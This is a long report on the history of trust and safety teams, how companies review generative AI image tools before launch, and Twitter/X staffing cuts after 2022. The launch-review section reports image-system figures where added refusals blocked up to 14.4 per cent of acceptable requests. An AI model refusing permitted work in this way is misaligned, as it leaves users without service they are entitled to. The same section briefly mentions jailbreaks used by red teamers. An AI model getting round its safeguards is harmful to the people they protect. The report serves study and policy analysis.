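# Trust and Safety Staff Cuts and the Launch of Generative AI Products

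## What trust and safety teams do and how they developed, 1995–2022

Trust and safety teams write and enforce the rules that protect people from abuse on online services. From late 2022, many internet companies cut these teams just as the companies began to release generative AI products. These products make text, images or video on request and can cause many of the same harms. Whether the cuts made the launches riskier depends on what the teams had been doing, and on whether their staff and skills moved to the groups that now test and approve AI products.

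Trust and safety refers to the teams and practices an online service uses to set rules against abuse, detect breaches and act on them. Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn distinguish it from information security in *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, the opening chapter of a draft Stanford textbook. A hacker who tricks a database into giving up private records makes the system do something its engineers never intended, whereas someone who sends a threat through a messaging service causes harm while the service works as designed. Abuse in this sense includes harassment, scams, hate speech, disinformation and the sexual exploitation of children. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, judges that such abuse causes most of the harm people suffer online from day to day, far more than hacking does.

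Content moderation, one part of this work, means reviewing what users post and removing, limiting or labelling what breaks the rules. A responsible AI team sets or applies principles for a company's AI products and is usually separate from trust and safety. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary or a careless user might. Trust and safety staff also did this with ordinary products, using a new feature as an abuser would to find overlooked weaknesses. Launch review is the process of checking a product and deciding whether to release it, and with what limits.

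### From customer service to a department

Before the commercial web, users helped govern many online communities. On Usenet, a network of discussion groups that two graduate students created in 1979, they voted on new groups and kept personal lists of people to ignore. The early web hosts dropped that model. *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again* (Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, 2023) draws partly on Ethan Zuckerman's experience building the moderation department at Tripod, one of the first sites to offer free personal homepages. Tripod had started as an online magazine for recent graduates and added homepages as an afterthought. Its founders did not foresee that people would use them to post pornography, violent images and pirated software.

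Zuckerman, who is not a lawyer, wrote Tripod's terms of service in late 1995. An "abuse" team inside the customer service department then began removing pages and closing accounts. Nobody had planned for child sexual abuse material. The FBI asked the company not to email this material because doing so raised awkward questions about whose servers were transmitting it. Instead, a Tripod employee periodically drove stacks of floppy disks 150 miles to the nearest field office.

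Other companies began in much the same way. Craig Newmark, who founded Craigslist in 1995, answered most of its customer service email himself and passed the hardest cases to a lawyer, Nicole Wong. When Wong later moved to Google, she found that its support staff were answering questions with almost no moderation policy beyond copyright and child pornography. At Facebook, Charlotte Willner led international user support before building the company's first safety operations team, according to a biography from the Stanford research centre PACS.

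These origins affected how companies measured the work. A support department tracks how fast staff answer and how often customers reopen a complaint. Stamos and colleagues point out that neither number measures how much harassment or hate speech a service contains, which a safety team needs to know.

Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci suggest several possible reasons why the hosts chose customer service over self-government, even though some of their own programmers had grown up in self-governing communities. Earlier virtual worlds such as LambdaMOO had a few hundred regular participants, while the new sites were gaining thousands of users a day. Unlike the students and technicians on the older networks, these users didn't share a background. Investors wanted proof that a small team, or a contractor, could govern the site cheaply. Complaints about copyright or defamation also needed quick answers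 from professionals.

Legal worry about moderation was greatest before 1996. In 1995, a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service with bulletin boards, could be liable as the publisher of an anonymous user's allegedly defamatory post because it moderated its boards. By that reasoning, a company could avoid liability only by moderating perfectly or not at all, since an honest but incomplete effort made it liable for whatever it missed.

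Congress removed the dilemma with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Under the section's first main part, a service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, so someone defamed by a Facebook user can sue the user but not Facebook. The second protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, even if the US Constitution protects that material as free speech. The immunity has exceptions for intellectual property, federal criminal law and, since 2018, sex trafficking. A company that learns of child sexual abuse material must report it but does not have to search for it.

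American companies could thus make nearly all their own rules, and a dating app and a children's game could take opposite positions on nudity. Sullivan (2023), in *Learning from the Past to Shape the Future*, credits this legal certainty with allowing websites to build moderation teams. David Sullivan directs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group, and so speaks for companies that benefit from the law, but the textbook's legal account makes the same point. This freedom also let management decide almost entirely how large a safety team was and how much authority it had.

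Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, trace the name "trust and safety" to a 1999 press release from eBay, the online auction site. In it, eBay announced its "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which offered customer support and easy access to escrow (a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive). In 2002 eBay appointed a former federal prosecutor to head a new "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, whose task was to spot fraud before money changed hands.

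Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, uses internal and external company documents to argue that eBay created its trust and safety department under corporate pressure as it grew from a startup into a public multinational. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had wanted a community whose members watched one another. Meg Whitman, who ran the company later, wanted a centrally regulated "well-lit marketplace". In Guarna's account, trust and safety combined the two ideas by presenting corporate surveillance of users as protection, which made central control acceptable to people who still thought of eBay as a community. The practice was also tested at eBay, in this account, and spread from there to other large platforms.

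*Histories and Ruptures in Platform Governance* (Guarna, de Keulenaar and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial and political pressure behind moderation at eBay and at CompuServe's CB Simulator, an early chat service. Tripod faced similar pressure from investors who wanted cheap and orderly growth. But Tripod was deleting pages before eBay had a name for this work, and the material on those floppy disks would have required a response under any business model. Corporate pressure explains how trust and safety departments were organized and described better than it explains why companies began removing material.

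The claim that eBay's practice spread to other platforms also needs some caution. *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams*, a chapter from the field's professional body, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), finds no standard pattern. Google's teams grew largely out of its efforts to stop people from manipulating search rankings and its rules for advertisers. Amazon's teams responded to fraudulent listings, and Yelp's to fake reviews.

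### Social media and the expansion after 2016

Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a team dedicated to moderation, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. The limited proactive work mostly targeted large-scale disruptive abuse, such as the bulk creation of accounts for spam. Then social media companies, first Friendster and Myspace and later Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, invited the public to post for everyone to see, and they had to keep pornography out of people's feeds to stay in business.

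From about 2004, companies increasingly wrote content rules centrally and used software to help enforce them. They published general guidelines but kept the detailed rules internal. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, give the companies' reasons: staff received threats, abusers could study any rules that were published, lawyers were unsure how far competitors were allowed to coordinate, and explaining a user's suspension could invade that user's privacy. Because of this secrecy, people in the field passed on what they knew over coffee or through mentoring, and new companies often had to rediscover problems that others had met years before.

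Outside vendors did much of the reviewing. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) summarises a decade of research on these front-line moderators, who had to meet quotas and accuracy targets for low pay and received little support after viewing violent or sexual material. Most public knowledge of trust and safety came from journalists and scholars who wrote about this group, and many outsiders came to think moderation was the whole job.

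Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election drew attention to other parts of trust and safety work. In September 2017 Facebook announced that it had found hundreds of fake accounts and about $100,000 of advertising from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation. The operators had posed as Americans and organised groups around divisive political topics, using Facebook's ordinary features without hacking it. A reviewer reading one post at a time would have found little wrong, because the deception was about who was posting. Stamos, whose team made the discovery, told the board's audit committee that the team had probably not caught everything, and that no other company had discussed similar findings that Facebook could compare with its own.

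Governments also pressed companies to act. In 2018 Germany began requiring social media companies to remove "manifestly illegal" speech within 24 hours or face very large fines. Killings and suicides broadcast on Facebook Live led companies to change how they tested livestreaming. The large social media firms put money into policy staff, moderators, automated detection, more languages, and specialists in particular kinds of abuse. Some of this spending anticipated problems, but much of it followed public failures. The video-calling company Zoom built up its own safety team in the spring of 2020, as the pandemic brought a flood of new users. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci quote members of that team, who wrote that such teams "are most often born in a crisis".

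A proposed law brought the field into public view. In spring 2017 the legal scholar Eric Goldman concluded from a draft bill against online sex trafficking that its drafters did not know how companies moderated content. The bill later created the 2018 exception to Section 230. Goldman's *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* recounts that organisers needed ten months and more than a hundred phone calls to persuade a dozen companies to present facts and figures about their moderation, on the record, at a conference at Santa Clara University in February 2018. More than 200 people attended the conference, called Content Moderation & Removal at Scale, and further events followed in Washington, New York and Brussels. Badiei and colleagues call the Santa Clara conference a major milestone for transparency. Also in 2018, YouTube and Facebook issued their first reports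 on how they enforced their guidelines.

The people who attended wanted to spend time with each other as much as they wanted the public to understand their work. Goldman looked for partners to build a lasting organization and found Clara Tsao, who had worked on moderation issues in government, and Adelin Cai, who had presented for Pinterest. Tsao incorporated the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) in November 2019. The founders launched it publicly in 2020, about 25 years after people began doing this work, with technology companies among its sponsors. A sister project took on education and research.

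### The work by function

TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* lists twelve functions in or close to trust and safety, from data science to public policy. Front-line review of posts is a task within the operations function. Stamos and colleagues show how several of the functions fit together using the example of SnickSnack, an invented company that decides to add short videos to its social media app, which is popular with younger people. They present the example as how a well-run organisation should work in theory, and say that real ones often fall short.

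Policy writers decide what a service allows and turn those decisions into guidance that a large workforce can apply consistently. How much they forbid depends on the product as well as the company. Google aims to keep information open in Search and removes results only in limited circumstances, such as to comply with local law. It bans much more in Google Ads, including hate speech, and adds editorial and technical requirements.

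Trust and safety teams start advising on a feature before it is built. At SnickSnack, the product manager registers the video project in an internal tracker, which prompts legal, privacy and security reviews. A policy manager sees the entry and arranges a safety review, where policy and operations staff discuss the kinds of abuse they already know about. Criminals have used SnickSnack's messages to arrange the sale of access to exploited children, and someone asks whether videos could be used to advertise it. The group realises that its existing tools cannot detect such advertisements in video. The team writes new enforcement guidance, and its engineers start on a video classifier, knowing that they have neither the time nor the training data to make it catch most cases. The chief executive has tied the launch to a quarterly call with investors, so it goes ahead even though the safety teams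 feel unready.

Operations staff run the daily review by managing queues, training and checking reviewers, and supervising outside vendors. At SnickSnack, they open separate queues for reports about the new videos and receive a great many. Only about 5 per cent of the reports of possible child exploitation turn out to involve content that breaks the rules. The important lead comes from a routine quality check. A manager notices a dozen apparently unrelated accounts posting similar videos of children, with identical phrases and similar locations, though no single video breaks a rule.

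The manager cannot tell whether the accounts are linked and refers the case to investigations. An investigator finds that the accounts use different phone numbers but the same mobile device. After getting a manager's permission to read the private messages, the investigator discovers that the owner is offering meetings with the children for money. This work requires special data access and tools, as well as familiarity with how offenders operate. SnickSnack's investigator came from the FBI.

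The legal response team handles the company's contact with the authorities. A SnickSnack lawyer who used to be a prosecutor files the report required by US law with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and contacts the FBI. When the company receives a search warrant, the legal team provides the full conversations. The investigator then disables the accounts while preserving the evidence.

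Detection engineers build systems that find abuse on a scale that human reviewers could not match. One of the 47 trust and safety professionals Shulruff and Menking interviewed in 2023 and 2024 recalled the execution videos that the Islamic State group released around 2014 and 2015. Each time staff took one down, somebody uploaded it again. The interviewee's team asked engineers for a tool that would find every match for a given video or image, so that staff could remove the copies in bulk. The interviewee said that even a thousand people would never have caught them all. Someone still has to identify the first copy, because a tool of this kind cannot recognise a new video.

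Crisis escalation gets an urgent case quickly to someone who can decide it. TSPA's *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team* describes handling high-profile or widespread incidents as part of operations. At GitLab, which hosts software code, certain labels on an abuse report trigger a page to the safety employee on call. GitLab's *Trust & Safety Team* handbook reserves "urgent" for abuse that is likely to disrupt the service or could do the company significant legal, financial or reputational damage. Both criteria concern risks to the company, so serious harm to one user would count as urgent only if it also met one of them.

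Shulruff and Menking state that most trust and safety professionals are not content moderators, but by professionals they mean technology companies' own employees, which excludes much of the contract workforce. If vendors' reviewers are included, moderators may well be the majority. For *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a report for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the consultancy Deloitte interviewed 26 trust and safety leaders after the cuts had begun. They reported teams ranging from 10 people to 40,000, including outsourced moderators. It is hard to tell from such totals how many people can trace a criminal network or advise on a launch.

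### Where the teams sat, and why companies treated them as a cost

Companies have put trust and safety under product, legal, operations or information security. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* distinguishes two basic arrangements. Most large technology companies chose a central team, which can apply the same rules across products and may be included in senior meetings. However, product managers can leave the team out when they expect it to object. Other companies spread safety staff among the business units, where they hear about a product early and can shape its design, but report to a manager whose growth target their work may endanger.

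A central team's influence depends a good deal on whom its leader reports to. A leader who reports to the chief executive has the clearest claim to priority. Under a chief operating officer, safety may lose when it conflicts with revenue, and under a chief legal officer, the team may concentrate on compliance and have less influence on new products. Twitter's general counsel, Alexander Macgillivray, also headed trust and safety for a time, according to a biography from Data & Society, a research institute.

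Facebook in 2017 was closer to the operating-officer model. Stamos recalls that product executives decided which features to ship and how to measure success, while Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, oversaw legal, policy, information security and most safety teams, along with other functions that Mark Zuckerberg did not consider critical. This is one participant's recollection, and Sandberg had rebuked him in front of colleagues over the Russian findings. But it matches the textbook's more general remark that safety leaders often have to influence decisions they have no authority over.

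Several of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said that colleagues saw their teams as cost centres, departments that spend money and bring in none directly, or as naysayers who blocked new products. This is partly because safety work is hard to measure. A product team can report monthly users and time spent, but when a safety team prevents a fraud or an assault, the company has no record of it. Companies could have measured how common hate speech or scams were on their services, but Stamos and colleagues write that companies tended to neglect such figures in favour of growth. Nearly all the teams in the DSIT study found it hard to put a commercial value on their work, and some colleagues regarded them as "friction" in normal business.

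The biggest companies in that study reported spending between $100 million and $5 billion on trust and safety, enough to attract attention. However, TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* attributes the field's growth partly to the realisation that unchecked abuse drives away users and reduces profits. eBay's early history supports that view, since few people will bid on an auction site where sellers keep the money and send nothing. But losses from weaker safety work tend to come late and are hard to trace to a particular decision, while the savings from a smaller team appear in the next budget.

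The field still appeared to be growing just before the cuts. An academic journal devoted to it began publishing in 2021, and the industry's Digital Trust & Safety Partnership started in February of that year. A researcher at Arizona State University, whose project site is titled *Trust & Safety*, had the impression, without counting, that job advertisements increased in 2021. The researcher also saw colleagues from civil society leave for technology companies as experts on gender-based violence, hate crimes and human rights. In the United States, companies still did most of this work voluntarily. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks and to report on their moderation, did not come into force until November 2022.

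## How a generative AI product is reviewed before launch, and what a loss of staff could change

The safety review at SnickSnack, the fictional company in the Stanford textbook, covered videos that users would make themselves. With a generative AI product, the company's own software makes harmful pictures within seconds for anyone who gets a request past its safeguards. The review is otherwise much the same.

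Before releasing a tool that edits uploaded photographs according to written requests, for example, a developer has to list the likely abuses, write a usage policy, build tests, red team the tool, add safeguards, and decide whether to release it. After release, the developer has to monitor use and escalate serious cases. Companies rarely publish the full record of a review, but many AI developers publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards and cover most of these steps.

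### From a list of abuses to a release decision

A product team can predict many of a tool's likely abuses from what it can do. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers an image generator built into ChatGPT, lists three abilities that set the generator apart from earlier models: transforming uploaded pictures, producing photorealistic results and following detailed instructions. The risks it links to these abilities include altered photographs that harm the people shown and illustrated instructions for making weapons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) added the risk of more convincing deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people or events.

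It is harder to work out who will misuse the tool, and how. Someone who has handled abuse reports will think of a teenager altering a classmate's photograph, or a customer faking damage to get a refund. Neither will state the purpose in the request, and the harm may occur on another service. Eissfeldt and Mukherjee worked in trust and safety at the Wikimedia Foundation and Google. Their 2023 paper, *Evaluating the Forces Shaping the Trust & Safety Industry*, describes abusers who gather an audience on a closely moderated platform and then steer it to one with looser rules. A reviewer who considers only what happens inside the editing tool will miss this kind of abuse.

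The usage policy turns the list into decisions about what to allow. A ban on sexual images of real people, for example, leaves unclear whether a clothing shop can change the colour of a bikini on a model. OpenAI's choices in 2025 show how specific the rules have to be. It barred edits to realistic photographs of children at launch and refused to imitate living artists. It allowed realistic images of adult public figures, which it had tried to block in its earlier DALL·E models, but let those people opt out.

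Policy writers from trust and safety have dealt with borderline cases and with rules that reviewers could not apply consistently. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Navigating Trust and Safety in the World of Generative AI*, the trust and safety executives Jeff Dunn and Alice Hunsberger write that good platform policies typically take years of consultation with experts, regulators and lawyers. They considered it dangerous, or at best imprecise, to have a generative AI tool do this work, though they wrote this when Google's chatbot was still called Bard.

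Testers then need a set of requests with known right answers, including acceptable requests, because a tool that refuses everything would pass a test that measured only harmful output. OpenAI measured both kinds of error in 2025, using conversations from outside red teamers. With filters on prompts and finished images, the system produced forbidden output in 4.5 per cent of cases and wrongly refused 5.9 per cent of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, forbidden output fell to 2.9 per cent, but the system wrongly refused 14.4 per cent of acceptable requests. On text prompts that OpenAI chose to reflect real use, the full system produced more forbidden output (6.8 per cent) but wrongly refused far fewer acceptable requests (0.7 per cent).

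The score depends a good deal on the choice of test requests. Investigators can contribute the euphemisms and innocent-looking sequences of requests that abusers use. Staff who have handled appeals know which legitimate users a filter tends to block.

Red teamers look for failures that the prepared tests don't cover. OpenAI gave its outside testers priority topics and let them develop jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). It then turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), specialist teams did the red teaming, and evaluators from outside the development team ran separate checks. Dunn and Hunsberger report that OpenAI hired trust and safety experts to red team ChatGPT before its release.

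Automated red teaming can test far more cases than manual testing can, but in 2025 OpenAI generated its artificial conversations from the policy, part by part. This method is good at finding where the tool breaks a rule and much less likely to find a harm that no rule covers.

Safeguards usually come in layers. In OpenAI's Images 2.0, one set of classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) checks the request. A separate AI model inspects the prompt and any uploaded picture, then checks the finished image before the user sees it. When OpenAI tried to provoke violations, 685 of the 3,112 images were forbidden. The prompt checks would have caught 77.2 per cent of the 685, and the image checks 87.3 per cent. Together they would have caught 96.1 per cent, leaving 27 that a user would have seen.

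OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a further check that considers the uploaded picture and the prompt together. A portrait of a neighbour and a request to add a police line-up are each harmless alone, but together they produce a false accusation. People who have investigated abuse can suggest which combinations to look for and when repeated attempts should lead to account limits.

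Someone then has to decide whether to release, restrict or delay the tool. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews models before launch. OpenAI restricted a release by banning edits to photographs of children, and promised to reconsider the ban. Trust and safety staff can tell decision-makers how badly an abuse hurts its victims and how hard it is to undo once the pictures have spread, but this helps only if the staff have some say in the decision. SnickSnack launched its videos although its safety teams felt unready. In the Gemini 3.1 Flash Image card, Google DeepMind states that ethics and safety reviews took place before release, but not what the reviewers found or whether they could have stopped the release.

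After launch, staff watch for abuse that the tests missed. OpenAI says it monitors Images 2.0 and 2.5 for misuse related to biological threats, using automated systems backed by human reviewers, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. An image-editing tool needs the same arrangement for sexual and fraudulent images. Investigators can link accounts that look unrelated, and an escalation team can get a victim's complaint to someone able to switch off a feature the same night. The first complaints may also reveal a category of abuse missing from the policy.

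### Hash matching and new images

Hash matching, one of the main tools that trust and safety teams built for social media, works poorly on generated pictures. It finds copies of known illegal images. After an analyst confirms that an image shows child sexual abuse, software reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, which companies can share without passing on the picture. When somebody uploads a file, the service computes its hash and looks for a match in a database. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others, called perceptual hashes, still match after someone crops or compresses the picture. Dunn and Hunsberger credit hash sharing with a dramatic fall in child sexual abuse material on platforms, but give no figure.

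A newly generated image isn't in the database because no analyst has seen it. Checking the upload often doesn't help either, because the image a user wants to sexualise may be an ordinary school or holiday photograph that nobody had reason to list.

OpenAI therefore combines hash matching with classifiers. It uses Safer, a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn, to compare uploads with known abuse material. OpenAI rejects confirmed matches, reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and bans the account. A Thorn classifier then looks for previously unknown abuse material in both uploads and generated images. Another classifier estimates whether an uploaded photograph shows a child. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97 per cent of the photorealistic children. About a fifth of the images it labelled as photorealistic children were something else,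 partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

Classifiers need more ongoing human judgement than a list of hashes does. Someone has to decide whether to accept more false alarms or more missed images, supply new examples, and review uncertain cases. A social media company that kept its hash-matching system but lost the people who did this work would have little protection against images not already on the list.

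### An invented example

In this invented example, an image-editing tool receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 5,000 (0.5 per cent) are abusive. Its filters catch 95 per cent of the abusive requests, so 250 get through.

Now suppose the policy omits a category that makes up 40 per cent of the abusive requests, perhaps sexualised edits of adults that stop short of full nudity. Nobody has built a filter for these requests, so all 2,000 succeed. The filters still catch 95 per cent of the other 3,000 and let 150 through. In total, 2,150 abusive requests succeed each day, more than eight times as many as before.

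The share of abuse that gets through is 1 − *cd*, where *c* is the share that the policy covers and *d* is the share of covered abuse that the filters detect. Here it is 1 − (0.6 × 0.95), or 43 per cent. A complete policy with filters that caught only 57 per cent would let through the same share. Raising the filters' detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent without changing the policy would stop another 120 requests a day. Adding the missing category to the policy would stop another 1,000, even if the filters caught only half of the abuse in that category.

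In this example, the gap in the policy matters more than the filters' accuracy because the gap is large. If the policy omitted only 2 per cent of the abuse, better filters would help more than closing the gap. A filter built for another category might also catch some of the omitted requests by chance. The count gives all abuse equal weight, although one image of a sexually abused child is far worse than many tasteless jokes.

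The company's own tests might not reveal the problem. If testers base their requests on the policy, they will still measure a detection rate of 95 per cent. OpenAI's figure of 96.1 per cent has the same limitation, because its automated grader judged images against OpenAI's policy.

A company can also have a rule without an effective safeguard to enforce it. Google's general usage policy forbids misinformation, according to its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*. But Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) tested Google's Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and reported in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* that it produced images supporting all 30 false claims they tried. A test of 30 chosen claims can't show how common such images are, but failure in every case looks more like a gap in what the filters cover than like a filter that sometimes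 errs.

Actual volumes can be much larger than in the example. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that people were creating 4 billion images a week with the company's products, or more than half a billion a day. No human team could inspect them all, so most of the daily checking has to be automatic. The number of people lost can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a staff cut. Losing a hundred reviewers might lower the detection rate somewhat, but losing the two people who understood non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without consent) could leave that whole category out of the policy.

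### The causal claim and its rivals

Launch risk is the chance that a company releases a product with a harmful flaw that a competent review could have found. The claim is that cuts to trust and safety staff raised this risk by weakening reviews, which led to more harmful launches. A review's capacity consists of staff numbers, tools, knowledge of abuse, and the authority to change or stop a launch, and a company can lose one of these while keeping the others.

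Staff cuts do not necessarily weaken a review. A contractor who checked reported posts may never have seen a product before its release, and a responsible AI team may have reviewed products both before and after the cuts. Even a weaker review leads to a harmful launch only if reviewers miss a flaw or fail to get it fixed, and people then exploit it.

Four other explanations could account for a harmful launch at a company that had cut its staff.

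Executives may have known about the risk and accepted it. Vergnolle (2026) argues this about X's Grok chatbot in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, attributing its missing guardrails to the pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. If executives had already decided to accept the risk, a larger team would have given them more warnings but probably wouldn't have changed their decision.

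Competition may have shortened testing, and a full team can find fewer problems in two weeks than in three months. Release dates alone are weak evidence of shorter testing, because each new version could reuse tests and safeguards from the last. OpenAI, for example, released Images 2.0 in April 2026, then version 2.5, and then version 2.6 in November.

Generative AI may have been too new for anyone to foresee some unfamiliar technical failures, but its newness is a weaker explanation for failing to foresee familiar abuse by a new method. People made fake nude pictures long before they could generate one by typing a sentence, and trust and safety teams had already dealt with the victims.

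Automation may have replaced the staff without weakening the review. Eissfeldt and Mukherjee wrote in 2023 that companies were discussing AI as a way to detect abuse faster and cut costs. OpenAI's monitoring model checks far more images than human reviewers could, so a smaller team might have more capacity than the larger one it replaced, provided someone has told the automated system what to look for.

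These explanations can overlap. Executives who care little about safety may both cut the team and accept a risky launch, so the two would occur together even if the cut had no effect on the launch. Executives can also accept the risk by cutting the team, because the cut removes the people who would have objected.

### Four tests for the cases

A staff cut can have caused a flaw in a product at launch only if it came before the launch, though a later cut may have slowed the response. Staff who left a week before release may already have written the policy and the tests, while staff who left a year earlier had no part in either. Showing that a cut came first proves little about its effect, because so many companies cut staff from late 2022 on that most later launches followed a cut.

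The claim that staff cuts contributed to a harm is much stronger if the lost staff handled that kind of harm. An example is a company that dismisses its specialists in sexual exploitation and then releases a tool that digitally undresses people. The loss of those specialists would not explain bad tax advice from the same company's chatbot. Outsiders often can't make this distinction because companies usually announce only how many people have left, not what they did.

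If an employee warned of the flaw before launch, someone still had the knowledge to find it. Executives may then have chosen to accept the risk, or the cuts may have left the remaining staff with too little authority to make anyone listen. If no warning is known, perhaps the company had lost the experts who would have found the flaw, or perhaps nobody could have foreseen it. The lack of a known warning is weak evidence, since most internal warnings never become public.

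Comparison with better-staffed companies can help show whether staff cuts contributed to a product's failure. The best comparison is between similar products released at about the same time. If companies with large, experienced teams had the same failure, new technology or competition becomes a more likely cause. If they avoided it, staffing is a plausible reason, but those companies may also have had more cautious executives or a less permissive product. A rival may also have avoided public embarrassment only because fewer people used its tool.

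A case that passes all of these tests would still not prove that the staff cut caused the harm. It would make other explanations less plausible, especially if the company had caught the same kind of abuse before an earlier launch.

### The EU duty to assess risk before deployment

The largest services in the European Union should have a document that helps answer these questions. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before deploying functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The assessment must cover related systems as well as the service itself, and consider how severe and how probable each risk is.

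A dated assessment could show whether the company had identified an abuse before launch and how it planned to respond. The European Commission announced an investigation into, among other things, whether X had made and submitted such an assessment for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The duty does not cover every AI developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the resulting obligations begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the obligations clearly cover the search function. Whether they cover the chat function remains open, though Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating it as a related system. It would be similarly unclear whether the obligations cover an image-editing tool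 inside ChatGPT.

Article 34 sets no minimum number of staff, but regulators can consider staffing when they judge whether a company has reduced a risk. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements, suggests that Meta give human reviewers adequate training and resources. Meta can still contest the finding.

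Since 2 December 2026, a separate EU rule has applied to AI tools that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, whatever the size of the provider's audience. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such images. A company that doesn't check for them in its launch review now risks breaking the law as well as harming people.

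## Staffing figures: how far trust and safety teams shrank

The best public figures on trust and safety cuts are for Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in late October 2022 and renamed X the following July. In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, asked X Corp., the company that runs the service, in a legal notice how many people had worked on safety before and after the purchase. For other companies, the evidence comes mostly from journalists, current and former staff, and the companies' own statements.

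### Twitter, October 2022 to May 2023

The regulator published X Corp.'s answers in the eSafety Commissioner's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024). The worldwide numbers were:

| Staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff (employees and contractors) | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators (employees) | 107 | 51 | −52% |
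| Content moderators (contractors) | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Twitter lost 30 per cent of its trust and safety staff overall, but 80 per cent of its safety engineers. The overall cut was smaller probably because the total includes contract moderators, 88 per cent of whom Twitter kept. Excluding both groups of moderators, the staff fell by 63 per cent, from 1,342 people to 493. The people in this count would be engineers, policy writers, investigators and other specialists, who are more likely than contract reviewers to have helped assess a new product.

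That calculation assumes X Corp. counted moderators in its global total, which isn't certain. For the Asia-Pacific region, X Corp. reported 111 trust and safety staff before the purchase, including contractors, but 2,053 content moderators, so it must have left most of the moderators out of the regional total. If it left them out of the global total too, the combined workforce was 6,782 and fell by 23 per cent. But Twitter would then have had more than 4,000 trust and safety workers who did not moderate content, which seems too many for a company with about 7,500 employees, even allowing for contractors.

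The eSafety Commissioner's press release accompanying the figures, *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, gives the fall in public policy staff as "almost 80 per cent" in one place and 78 per cent in another. Both refer to the drop from 68 people to 15, and 78 per cent is more exact. Public policy staff deal with governments and outside groups, and X Corp. counted them separately from safety engineers, whose numbers fell by 80 per cent. The release also describes the 30 per cent fall in all trust and safety staff as "a third", which would have meant about 140 more job cuts.

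X Corp. supplied these numbers itself, and the regulator found that several of its answers were incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant at the deadline. The company later corrected some of them. Even so, a company risks a penalty for giving false figures in response to a legal notice, but usually not for giving them to a reporter. The figures end in May 2023, before the chatbot Grok came out, and do not cover its developer, xAI.

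Staffing figures show only the net change. If a company loses 100 experienced investigators and hires 100 beginners, its head count stays the same. Yoel Roth, who ran trust and safety at Twitter until two weeks after its purchase, described the turnover there in an interview that Poynter (2023) published in June 2023. He said a "vanishingly small number" of the roughly 200 people he had led were still at the company, including one person from his core team of policy staff and investigators. He called Twitter's trust and safety work at that point "nonexistent".

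That word can't be literally true, because X Corp. had counted 2,849 trust and safety staff a month earlier. Roth had been gone for seven months and had been in a bitter public dispute with Musk. But Roth's count and X Corp.'s are compatible. Roth explained in the same interview that estimates of Twitter's trust and safety staff ranged from 200 to several thousand, depending on whether they included engineers, operations staff and the contractors who did the front-line reviewing. Two hundred people were about 5 per cent of the 4,062, so almost all of them could leave without changing the total much.

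Small cuts could also remove senior people. In *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*, Wagner (2023), citing unnamed sources, reported that Twitter had dismissed at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore on a Friday night in January. They included the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region and staff who handled misinformation policy, appeals and state media. A dozen people were about 0.3 per cent of the workforce X Corp. later reported. Ella Irwin, Roth's successor, confirmed that several people had left but disputed some of the areas named. She said Twitter had put some teams under one leader instead of two, cut areas without enough "volume" to justify them, and added staff to appeals.

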